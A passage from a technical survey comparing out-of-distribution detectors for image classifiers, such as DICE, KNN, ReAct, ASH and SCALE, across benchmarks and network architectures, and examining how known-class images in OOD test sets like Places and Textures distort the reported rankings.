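Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently performs best. ReAct and ASH are very strong on ImageNet but less competitive on CIFAR, while KNN does well on small datasets but has no clear advantage on large ones. Six of the post-hoc detectors they tested each rank first in at least one of the eight columns of results.

| Known classes | Best on near-OOD | Best on far-OOD |
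|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KNN, 90.64% | ViM, 93.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest logit, 81.05% | RMDS, 82.92% |
| ImageNet-200 | Temperature scaling, 83.69% | ASH, 93.90% |
| ImageNet | ASH, 78.17% | ASH, 95.74% |

Some of these leads are tiny. On CIFAR-100, using the largest logit as the score beats the energy score by 0.14 points on near-OOD images, which is within the variation between training runs. The differences on CIFAR-10 are much larger. ASH is more than 12 points below the energy score on both groups, with standard deviations of at most 2.6 points.

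Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. But the ranking also changes within their own results, which use the same networks, images and tuning procedure for every method. The methods' relative performance must therefore also depend on the dataset or network, which inconsistent evaluation may have hidden.

For ASH, Guglielmo and Masana's measurements of activations offer a plausible reason. OOD images have more peaked activations than in-distribution images on the ImageNet ResNet-50 but not on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so scaling can worsen detection on the ResNet-18.

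KNN may be less effective when there are more classes, because features from a thousand classes cover more directions than features from ten, so an unknown image is more likely to lie near some training image. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet share their OOD test sets, so comparing them gives a rough check. KNN's far-OOD lead over energy shrinks from 2.3 points on ImageNet-200 to 0.7 on ImageNet, and its near-OOD deficit grows from 0.9 to 4.8. This fits the explanation, but the network also changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

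A user who cannot test the detectors on realistic OOD images may care most about avoiding a bad result. Across the eight columns, ReAct ranges from 0.8 points below the energy score to 4.2 points above it. KNN falls as much as 4.8 points below the energy score, DICE 9.2 and ASH 12.7. ReAct is the safest of the four on these networks, although it does not lead in any column.

### Which of the early gains held up

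The next table compares each method's gain over the energy score in the early papers with its gain on OpenOOD. Each figure is the change in AUROC points, averaged over all the OOD sets in each test.

| Method | ImageNet, early papers | ImageNet, OpenOOD | CIFAR-10, early papers | CIFAR-10, OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | +4.6 | −0.2 | +0.7 | −7.7 |
| KNN | −1.8 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| ReAct | +6.8 | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
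| ASH | +9.0 | +4.7 | +2.0 | −12.6 |

The early ASH figures are for ASH-S. KNN's results changed least. Its early CIFAR-10 results also came from a ResNet-18, while those for the other three methods came from the DenseNet-101. On ImageNet, ReAct and ASH keep about half of their gains, and DICE keeps none of its gain on average.

DICE's result is surprising given the large improvement that Sun and Li report on ImageNet, but the difference is partly due to the metric. Their improvement of 23.7 points in FPR95 corresponds to only 4.6 points in AUROC, which OpenOOD uses for its main results.

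The test sets explain another part of the difference. Sun and Li did not test on near-OOD sets for ImageNet. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, DICE's AUROC is 2.8 points lower than the energy score's, but on the far-OOD sets it is 1.5 points higher.

But DICE's far-OOD gain also shrank in OpenOOD, although iNaturalist and Textures appear in both tests. In Sun and Li's results, DICE raised AUROC by 4.5 points on iNaturalist and 4.3 on Textures. If those gains had stayed the same, DICE would have to lower AUROC by 4.4 points on OpenImage-O, the third far-OOD set, to give OpenOOD's average. Either DICE lowers AUROC considerably on OpenImage-O, or its gains on the two shared sets also shrank. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 is about one point more accurate than Sun and Li's, so the weights or the image processing may differ too.

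The change of network is the most likely cause of DICE's loss on CIFAR-10. Three of OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets (SVHN, Textures and Places365) were also in Sun and Li's test, and only MNIST is new. DICE lowers the far-OOD average by 7.0 points, so for MNIST alone to explain the loss, its AUROC would have to drop by 28 points. ASH's large loss on the same ResNet-18 also suggests that the network is the cause, since ASH changes the activations, not the weights.

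DICE's results change similarly on CIFAR-100. It raised AUROC by 6.0 points on the DenseNet, but on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 it lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points and raised far-OOD AUROC by only 0.2 points.

Sun and Li chose DICE's sparsity parameter p on Gaussian noise, so OpenOOD's search on real images was a better way to tune it. Stricter tuning therefore cannot explain DICE's decline, though it might explain the decline of a method whose parameters were originally fitted to the test images. Since p = 0 gives the plain energy score, DICE's loss of 9.2 near-OOD points on CIFAR-10 means that the search either did not include values close to zero or chose a worse value because the validation images were misleading.

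### Newer results for SCALE

Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 tests supply the missing SCALE results. Their averages for the energy score differ from Zhang and colleagues' by at most 0.01 points on each of the four benchmarks, so the two sets of figures can be combined. The table shows AUROC averaged over all near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
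| Energy | 90.0% | 80.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| DICE | 82.3% | 79.8% | 87.2% | 83.8% |
| KNN | 92.2% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| ReAct | 89.3% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| ASH | 77.4% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| SCALE | 85.2% | 81.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

SCALE has the best average on both ImageNet benchmarks. Its result on the full ImageNet is well confirmed, since Xu and colleagues' own figures average 90.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, it is 4.8 points below the energy score with this network, though it was 2.7 points above it with the DenseNet-101. Good results on one CIFAR-10 network evidently do not carry over to another, even for a method that does well on ImageNet.

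*AdaSCALE* (2025), which proposes a successor to SCALE, also tests SCALE on a ResNet-50 after ISH, a short extra round of training that Xu and colleagues introduced alongside SCALE. SCALE's AUROC was 76.41% on near-OOD images and 95.62% on far-OOD images, while Xu and colleagues report 84.01% and 96.79% for the same combination. The 7.6-point difference on near-OOD images may be because the two groups used different trained weights or different percentiles.

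How much AdaSCALE appears to improve on SCALE depends on which SCALE result is used as the baseline. *AdaSCALE* claims near-OOD gains over SCALE of 12.56% in FPR@95 and 5.82% in AUROC, and far-OOD gains of 20.46% and 1.21%. These must be relative changes, because SCALE's far-OOD FPR@95 was only 20.77%. AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC is therefore about 80.9%, 4.4 points above SCALE in the same test but 3.2 points below the result that Xu and colleagues published for SCALE.

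The same test also adds corrupted and redrawn pictures of known classes to the ID images. SCALE's near-OOD AUROC then falls to 48.40%, slightly worse than chance. The claimed relative gain of 5.87% would raise it only to about 51%.

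## Tests across architectures and training methods

Most of the gains reported so far come from ResNets and DenseNets trained with cross-entropy loss. Newer classifiers use other activation functions, normalisation layers and training recipes, and several detectors fail on some of them. Two groups that developed competing methods ran the most detailed tests. Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with earlier methods on five ImageNet networks. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested earlier methods on six ImageNet networks and five types of CIFAR network.

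### ImageNet networks beyond ResNet-50

EfficientNet-B0 is a small convolutional network designed to save computation. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and T and B are two sizes of it. The table shows the AUROC that Guglielmo and Masana report, averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
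|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03% | 76.76% | 69.36% | 59.36% | 72.35% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 84.27% | 77.87% | 80.85% | 79.12% |
| DICE | 83.80% | 43.32% | 57.78% | 58.10% | 75.53% |
| ASH-P | 85.44% | 63.24% | 31.68% | 16.89% | 22.32% |
| ASH-B | 88.75% | 47.50% | 31.01% | 65.33% | 52.57% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 56.18% | 32.59% | 26.86% | 22.68% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 59.05% | 60.10% | 65.22% | 68.64% |
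| RAS | 86.55% | 83.78% | 83.31% | 84.86% | 81.48% |

SCALE is the best method on ResNet-50 but does worse than the plain energy score on three of the other four networks. ASH-S's AUROC falls from 89.68% on ResNet-50 to 22.68% on ViT-B/16, where an OOD image scores higher than an ID image in about 77% of pairs. DICE falls below chance on EfficientNet-B0. ReAct is the only older method that improves on the energy score on all five networks.

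These figures may understate what DICE and ASH-P can do, because both almost match the energy score when p is close enough to zero. The results for ASH on ConvNeXt-T are also inconsistent. The detailed results list an AUROC of 70.86% for a method called "ASH", but all three versions of ASH score between 31% and 33% in the main comparison.

Hassan and colleagues chose the methods' parameters without using OOD images. Their averages, again in AUROC, cover iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O. Swin-B is a larger version of the transformer Swin-T.

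| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-V2 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.98% | 82.72% | 80.70% | 82.48% | 74.25% | 81.84% |
| Energy | 86.99% | 87.50% | 86.27% | 75.60% | 87.33% | 62.45% |
| ReAct | 92.44% | 89.56% | 88.64% | 86.03% | 87.50% | 85.45% |
| DICE | 89.84% | 88.44% | 88.23% | 44.54% | 84.21% | 35.27% |
| ASH-S | 94.27% | 92.73% | 90.35% | 54.87% | 85.96% | 16.52% |
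| SCALE | 94.71% | 91.83% | 92.04% | 56.31% | 88.14% | 28.54% |
| KNN | 81.78% | 71.72% | 70.87% | 74.72% | 86.76% | 86.96% |

DICE scores 43% on EfficientNet-B0 in one paper and 45% in the other, even though the two groups tuned it differently and used partly different test sets. Poor tuning by one group therefore probably doesn't explain DICE's failure on this network.

Two papers report different results for ConvNeXt-B. On the five test sets that both use, the energy score's average AUROC is 82.6% in Hassan and colleagues' results and 59.4% in Guglielmo and Masana's. For ASH-S, the averages are 80.4% and 26.9%. The trained weights may differ, or the two groups may have edited the features at different points in the network. Either way, a result for one copy of ConvNeXt-B may not apply to another.

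### Negative features and the scaling ratio

Guglielmo and Masana trace the failures of ASH and SCALE to negative features. Penultimate activations can be negative in eight of the ten models they list from among the most accurate on ImageNet. ASH-S and SCALE use the multiplier $e^r$, where $r = Q/Q_p$. This ratio is at least 1 for rectified features, but it can fall to zero or below when features can be negative.

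The three constructed images below have the same two largest activations. The percentile cutoff keeps only those two, so the denominator of the ratio is 4 for all three.

| Features | Sum of all | r | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| (3, 1, −2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1, −3, −3) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The multiplier now depends on how negative the remaining features are and no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread. It can also fall below 1 and shrink the logits.

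ViT-B/16 applies layer normalisation just before its final layer. This subtracts the mean from each image's features, so they sum to zero apart from the effect of a learned scale and shift. If r is close to zero for every image, SCALE should behave almost like the energy score, and ASH-S almost like ASH-P, which prunes without scaling. The results on ViT-B/16 fit this prediction: SCALE is within four points of energy, and ASH-S and ASH-P differ by 0.4 points.

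This suggests that pruning causes most of the loss in ASH-S's performance on this transformer. ASH keeps the highest activations and sets the rest to zero, including all the strongly negative ones. This can remove strong evidence for a known class, because a feature of −3 with a weight of −1 adds 3 to a logit, as much as a feature of 3 with a weight of 1. Guglielmo and Masana mark ASH-P, but not ASH-S or SCALE, as applicable to transformers in their overview of methods, yet ASH-P has the lowest AUROC of the eight methods on ViT-B/16.

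Scaling can still work when some features are negative. Hassan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR with four activation functions. SiLU and GELU are smooth variants of ReLU that allow slightly negative values, and tanh produces values between −1 and 1. The table shows FPR95 on CIFAR-100, averaged over the usual six OOD sets.

| Activation | Energy | DICE | SCALE | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
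| ReLU | 70.86% | 56.90% | 48.10% | 67.00% |
| SiLU | 71.07% | 55.41% | 52.77% | 83.83% |
| GELU | 69.34% | 58.32% | 48.79% | 62.12% |
| Tanh | 70.73% | 59.74% | 56.40% | 83.45% |

SCALE beats the energy score with all four activation functions, though its lead is smallest with tanh. SiLU never goes below about −0.28 and GELU never below about −0.17, so the sum of the features can easily stay positive, but this argument does not apply to tanh.

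AdaSCALE shows that scaling can also work on the newer ImageNet networks. It sets the percentile for each image based on how much a small change to the pixels shifts the activations. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, one of its two versions had an AUROC between 82% and 86% on EfficientNet-B0, both ConvNeXts and ViT-B/16, slightly higher than RAS on each. However, RAS had a lower FPR95 on all four networks. AdaSCALE also needs an extra backward pass through the network for every test image.

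### Why DICE fails on some networks

DICE does not use the scaling ratio, so its failures need another explanation. Positive and negative activations can cancel in the averages that DICE uses, but cancellation alone doesn't explain the results. DICE beats the energy score on ViT-B/16, where features are often negative, and does far worse than energy on EfficientNet-B0, whose SiLU activations can be only slightly negative.

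Hassan and colleagues point to layer normalisation and newer activation functions as causes of the failure, because they say these make ID and OOD features overlap more. Their ResNet-18 experiment suggests that the activation function alone is not enough to cause it, since DICE improved on energy with all four functions on both CIFAR datasets. Layer normalisation can't explain the result on EfficientNet-B0, because that network uses batch normalisation.

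DICE's failures may be related to a weak energy score. The two papers together compare DICE with energy eleven times on ImageNet. In the five cases where energy has an AUROC above 80%, DICE's AUROC is within about three points of it. In the other six, DICE ranges from 3 points better to 33 points worse. Both scores rely on the size of the logits, which is a poor signal on some of these networks.

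The ablations on ResNet-50 suggest how pruning could worsen detection. Most of DICE's gain there came from removing weights that pull a logit down on ID images, which helps if their units are more active on ID images than on OOD images. If OOD images activate the units more strongly, pruning raises their logits more and can reverse the ranking, which would explain an AUROC below 50%. In a plot by Hassan and colleagues, the average activations of EfficientNet-B0 hardly separate ImageNet pictures from textures, so the difference in activation that DICE relies on may be missing. Neither paper tests this explanation directly by measuring the pruned contributions on EfficientNet-B0.

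ReAct's gains are also smaller when measured against MSP instead of the energy score. On ViT-B/16, MSP has an AUROC of 81.03%, higher than energy, ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE, and only 0.45 points below RAS. The successful edits therefore mostly close the gap between the energy score and MSP. In tests by Hassan and colleagues, however, ReAct beats MSP by about four points on EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-B.

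### Distance scores on transformers

The main comparison by Guglielmo and Masana covers only methods that edit features or weights. Their detailed results also include distance scores, which do better on ViT-B/16. The figures are again AUROC, averaged over the same five test sets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 82.55% | 84.13% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.72% | 87.18% |
| RMDS | 82.63% | 87.60% |
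| ViM | 84.44% | 86.51% |
| RAS | 86.55% | 81.48% |

Eight methods in the detailed results outperform RAS on the transformer, including all four others in this table. The Mahalanobis score gains 20 points, moving from far behind KNN to three points ahead. KNN's average changes little, but its AUROC falls from 97.09% to 91.12% on Textures and rises from 86.41% to 91.46% on iNaturalist, leaving the two nearly equal.

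Sun and colleagues found a different ranking in 2022. On their ViT-B/16, KNN had a lower FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score on all four datasets: 7.30% on iNaturalist, 48.40% on SUN, 56.46% on Places and 39.91% on Textures. In the newer results, Mahalanobis beats KNN on iNaturalist in both AUROC and FPR95, while KNN still leads on Textures. The model weights or detector versions probably differ, so these tests don't show which distance works better on vision transformers in general.

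In Hassan and colleagues' tests, KNN has the highest AUROC on Swin-B of the seven methods in the table above. It stays above 70% on all six networks, while DICE, ASH-S and SCALE fall below 40% on Swin-B. But KNN is 5 to 16 points worse than the energy score on the older convolutional networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2.

KNN also outperforms the other existing methods on near-OOD images with Swin-B. Its AUROC averages 77.16% over SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O (unusual images from outside ImageNet's classes), compared with 73.84% for ReAct and 48.14% for DICE. MSP and energy have identical figures on all three sets with this network, so one row was probably copied by mistake.

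### DICE and KNN on the same CIFAR networks

The original papers tested DICE and KNN on different CIFAR networks, which made their results hard to compare. Hassan and colleagues ran both methods on five architectures. The table shows average FPR95 on the usual six OOD sets.

| Network | CIFAR-10: Energy | DICE | KNN | CIFAR-100: Energy | DICE | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | 22.54% | 14.51% | 13.31% | 60.59% | 44.91% | 42.17% |
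| ResNet-18 | 35.61% | 30.92% | 30.43% | 70.86% | 56.90% | 67.00% |
| ResNet-34 | 26.04% | 23.00% | 31.18% | 70.30% | 55.17% | 65.78% |
| WideResNet | 22.44% | 22.91% | 16.21% | 68.77% | 55.02% | 52.49% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 39.75% | 36.86% | 49.09% | 72.65% | 64.78% | 85.65% |

DICE and KNN each perform better in five of the ten direct comparisons. DICE is more consistent, since it improves on energy in nine cases and is only 0.5 points worse in the tenth. KNN improves on energy in seven cases but is much worse on MobileNet-V2. Hassan and colleagues' formula for KNN averages the distances to the k nearest images and leaves out normalisation. But KNN's low FPR95 of 16.05% on Textures with their ResNet-50 suggests that their code normalises the features, because Sun and colleagues' detector failed almost completely without this step.

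With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DICE raised AUROC slightly in Hassan and colleagues' test but lowered it sharply in OpenOOD's. Hassan and colleagues report an average gain of 0.55 points over six test sets. Three of these are SVHN, Textures and Places365, on which DICE lost an average of 8.0 points in OpenOOD. If DICE had lost as much on them in Hassan and colleagues' test, AUROC on the other three sets would have had to rise by about 9 points on average. That is implausible, because the energy score already exceeds 98% on those three sets with DenseNet-101.

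The ResNet-18 architecture alone therefore doesn't explain DICE's loss on OpenOOD. The training recipe or the choice of p must also matter. SCALE shows the same contrast, gaining 2.0 AUROC points over energy in one test and losing 4.8 in the other, although the tests use different sets of OOD images.

This also qualifies Guglielmo and Masana's observation that OOD images had weaker top activations than ID images on all three of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks, whose ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. They conclude that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset. But the three networks may share details of their training, so the architecture may not be the cause.

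### DAVIS: keeping what average pooling discards

Convolutional networks usually reduce each channel's grid of activations to its mean. Hassan and colleagues argue that the mean discards useful information about how strongly the activations peak and vary. Their method, DAVIS (Dominant Activations and Variance for Increased Separation), computes the mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and maximum $m_i$ of each channel's grid. One version adds the standard deviation to the mean, and the other uses only the maximum:

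$$\tilde h_i = \mu_i + \gamma\sigma_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde h_i = m_i.$$

For example, two channels with grids (0, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a mean of 1, so average pooling gives them the same feature. Their standard deviations are 1.73 and 0, so the first version of DAVIS, with γ = 2, gives them features of 4.46 and 1.

An existing detector, such as KNN, DICE or SCALE, then scores the new features, but the original features still determine the label. Hassan and colleagues chose γ using ID images with added Gaussian noise. The next table shows average FPR95 for the version that uses the mean and standard deviation.

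| Network | Known classes | Detector | Without DAVIS | With DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | ImageNet | KNN | 69.14% | 37.17% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | KNN | 67.21% | 39.43% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | SCALE | 98.68% | 46.99% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.92% | 13.49% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | DICE | 56.90% | 36.19% |

The gains are large on every network except ResNet-50. SCALE's recovery on EfficientNet-B0 also fits the explanation based on negative features. With γ = 2, a feature is negative only if the channel's mean lies more than two standard deviations below zero, so most features should become positive and the scaling ratio should work again. But the paper reports the best combination of DAVIS and detector for each network, which favours DAVIS. On EfficientNet-B0, the fairer comparison is with ReAct's 59.11%,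 the best result without DAVIS.

The maximum is less reliable. With KNN, it raised FPR95 on ConvNeXt-B from 67.21% to 80.67%. DAVIS summarises a grid of activations, so it doesn't apply directly to ViT-B/16, which classifies images from a single summary vector.

Hassan and colleagues support DAVIS with a proof that it widens the gap between average ID and OOD logits. They observe that most channels have a higher standard deviation on ID images, so adding the standard deviation widens the gap between ID and OOD features. To extend this to the logits, they treat the gap as widening equally for every unit and assume that each class's weights have a non-negative sum. If the changes are unequal, units with negative weights could still shrink the gap between the logits.

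The paper justifies the assumption about the weights on the grounds that adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the softmax probabilities. But adding the constant shifts all of an image's logits by the same amount, which depends on the image's features, so the energy score changes. The measurements are therefore better evidence for DAVIS than the proof is.

### The same architecture with different weights

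Changing only the trained weights can alter a detector's performance as much as changing the architecture. Guglielmo and Masana report results for two ResNet-50s on the same five OpenOOD test sets. The Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 was 71.9% with OpenOOD's default weights and 49.5% with the weights from the *Mahalanobis++* experiments. RMDS's average FPR95 rose from 50.6% to 62.5%, reversing the two detectors' ranking. Small differences between the implementations may account for part of this, but the results are a reason to test a detector on the weights it will be used with.

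### Contrastive training and KNN+

Cross-entropy loss rewards a high logit for the correct class and does not directly require images of that class to have similar features. Supervised contrastive loss does. During training, the network turns each image i into a vector $z_i$ of length 1. Let P(i) be the other images in the batch with the same class, and let τ be a small positive constant, the temperature. The loss for image i is

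$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

The numerator grows with the similarity between two images of the same class, and the denominator grows with the first image's similarity to every other image in the batch. Suppose the batch contains one other image of the same class, with a cosine of 0.9, and two images of other classes, each with a cosine of 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.0007. If one of the images from another class has a cosine of 0.8 instead, the loss rises to 0.31, and training pushes that image away.

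This suits KNN because the loss and the KNN score both depend on angles between feature vectors. KNN+ had an average FPR95 of 11.07% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.15% for KNN on a network trained with cross-entropy.

On ImageNet, contrastive training closes most of KNN's gap to DICE. KNN+, the contrastively trained version, had an FPR95 of 38.47% on the same four OOD sets, 3.7 points higher than DICE on an ordinary ResNet-50, and their AUROCs were almost equal. Because KNN+ requires this training, it suits users who are about to train a classifier but is of little use with a downloaded model that is already trained. Contrastive training also doesn't produce a final classification layer, which has to be trained separately.

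### Networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned transformers

Pretraining can also change which detector works best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared convolutional networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned vision transformer. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

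They measured how far each OOD dataset lies from the known data using CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. They combined four distances between CLIP's features and sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SVHN fell in the middle group and Places365 and Textures in the far group, whereas all three are in OpenOOD's far group.

These tests also use metrics other than AUROC. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the share of accepted images that are errors as the threshold varies. A generalised version, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images. If a detector accepts five of ten images and one of the five is an error, the risk is 20% for AURC and 10% for AUGRC. Both metrics count a misclassified in-distribution image as an error, so rejecting it improves the detector's score,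 whereas it lowers the AUROC.

Scores based on class probabilities, such as MSP, were best at detecting misclassified ID images on both the convolutional networks and the transformer. For OOD images far from the known data, scores based on the geometry of the features did best on the convolutional networks. These included NNGuide, which weights neighbours by their energy scores. On the transformer, GradNorm was consistently competitive, as was a score that measures how well a form of principal component analysis reconstructs the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features largely determine which detector works.

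They relate these results to neural collapse, a pattern late in training in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means spread out at equal angles. Under ideal collapse, the cosine between two class means, after subtracting the overall mean, is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, or −0.11 for ten. Distances to class means and decision boundaries are more informative when classes are compact and well separated. This fits the success of KNN+, whose contrastive training also pulls each class together.

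The transformer had been pretrained and the convolutional networks had not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. The result for GradNorm also does not hold for larger transformers trained on other data. Guglielmo and Masana report an AUROC of 40.76%, worse than chance, for GradNorm on ViT-B/16 for ImageNet, while Hassan and colleagues report 82.24% on Swin-B.

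## Audits of the test images and of experimental procedure

OOD test sets often include images that show the classifier's classes, and small changes to the experiment often change the ranking of detectors, although the benchmark comparisons depend on neither happening.

### Known classes in the OOD test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if any of the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and left out unclear cases. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the shares of ID images they found, give the best results a perfect detector could reach if it treated those images like any other ID images.

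| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |

Some of these images come from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, as the Places category "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images show a known object by chance, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in the Textures category "striped". With samples of 400, the larger shares could be off by about five percentage points.

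About 595 of every 1,000 Places images show a known class, and a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images accepts about 565 of them. Its lowest measured FPR95 is therefore 56.5%, even if it rejects all 405 true OOD images.

Published results are often below this floor. KNN had an FPR95 of 10.90% on Textures, and ReAct had 33.85% on Places, so both must reject many images that contain objects from ImageNet classes. Even if every Textures image that KNN accepted showed an ImageNet class, KNN would accept only 43% of the Textures images that show one, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images.

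### How contamination distorts comparisons

Let q be the share of test images that show a known class, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f its FPR95 on the true OOD images. The measured value is then

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = q\,a + (1-q)\,f.$$

A lower measured value can come from rejecting more true OOD images or from failing to recognise known objects. In this made-up example, q is 60%.

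| Detector | Accepts, known classes | Accepts, true OOD | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 46% |

Detector A is better on both kinds of image, but B gets the better result. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a real case, a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and was confident enough to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the content for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so it rejected the image and was scored as correct.

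They also measured the effect by removing the contaminated images from their samples. With a vision transformer, FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore reduced the Mahalanobis score's measured advantage over MSP.

The formula also shows which differences between DICE and KNN on ImageNet are reliable. Since a must lie between 0 and 1, each measured FPR95 limits the true FPR95 to a range. The ranges below assume that the estimated shares are exact.

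| OOD set | DICE, measured | DICE, possible true value | KNN, measured | KNN, possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 25.63% | 24–26% | 59.77% | 59–61% |
| Textures | 31.72% | 8–43% | 10.90% | 0–15% |
| Places | 46.49% | 0–100% | 78.15% | 46–100% |

DICE leads KNN by at least 32 points on iNaturalist, however the two detectors classify the contaminated images. KNN is probably still better on Textures, but the ranges overlap. The result on Places is weak evidence of how the detectors perform on true OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not check SUN, the other set of scenes in this comparison.

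OpenOOD uses SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. If the images of known classes in SSB-hard scored like other ID images, a perfect detector would average only about 90% AUROC over the two sets. The low near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore partly reflect mislabelled images. OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks should have less of this problem, because Zhang and colleagues leave out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the known classes.

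### NINCO, a set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid these errors. They first used dictionary definitions and biological classifications to choose varied, difficult categories outside ImageNet's classes. They applied the last criterion strictly. For example, they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because ImageNet's orangutan class lists the general word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

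They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Each image appeared next to a vision transformer's five most likely classes, to remind them which of the 1,000 to look for. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the intended object was missing. This left 5,879 images in 64 categories, more than half of them animal, plant and other species.

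Their main measure is FPR95 averaged over the 64 categories, so each category counts equally. They tested 26 networks, some pretrained on larger collections such as ImageNet-21K. The table shows six of the 26.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | Energy | ReAct | KNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 72.4% | 77.9% | 97.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No | 72.0% | 79.6% | 75.1% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
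| ConvNeXt-B | No | 64.7% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 47.2% | 43.3% | 40.5% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 69.5% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 51.9% | 36.9% | 38.5% | 62.7% | 27.5% |

NINCO weakens the case for KNN on ImageNet. KNN was worse than MSP on 15 of the 26 networks, better on ten and equal on one. Its errors are concentrated in certain categories. On the pretrained ViT-B/16, KNN accepted 99% of the pictures of French fries but none of the gramophones. On the same network, the Mahalanobis score accepted 3% of the French fries, so the network's features contain the information needed to reject them.

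ReAct's results depend heavily on pretraining. It beat MSP on eight of the nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, but on only three of the twelve trained on ImageNet alone. It failed on ResNet-50, which is surprising because most published evidence for ReAct comes from that architecture. This ResNet-50 is more accurate than the ones in the early tests, at 80.4% compared with about 75%, so its training probably differed. Bitterwolf and colleagues also capped activations at the 99th percentile of training activations, while the original paper used the 90th. They did not test DICE, ASH or SCALE.

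Pretrained networks may have an unfair advantage if they have already seen the OOD categories. Many NINCO categories also exist in ImageNet-21K, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compared results on categories with and without this overlap. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped.

The ranking of methods on the pretrained ViT-B/16 also changed between the older test sets and NINCO. ViM was best on the older sets, while the Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO, where RMDS rose from sixth place to second. Contamination may not fully explain the change, since NINCO also shows different kinds of objects.

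### Simple synthetic images

A camera fault or a covered lens can produce an image with no object in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 tests with 400 computer-generated images each, including random noise, blurred noise, coloured stripes and plain black, white or grey images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

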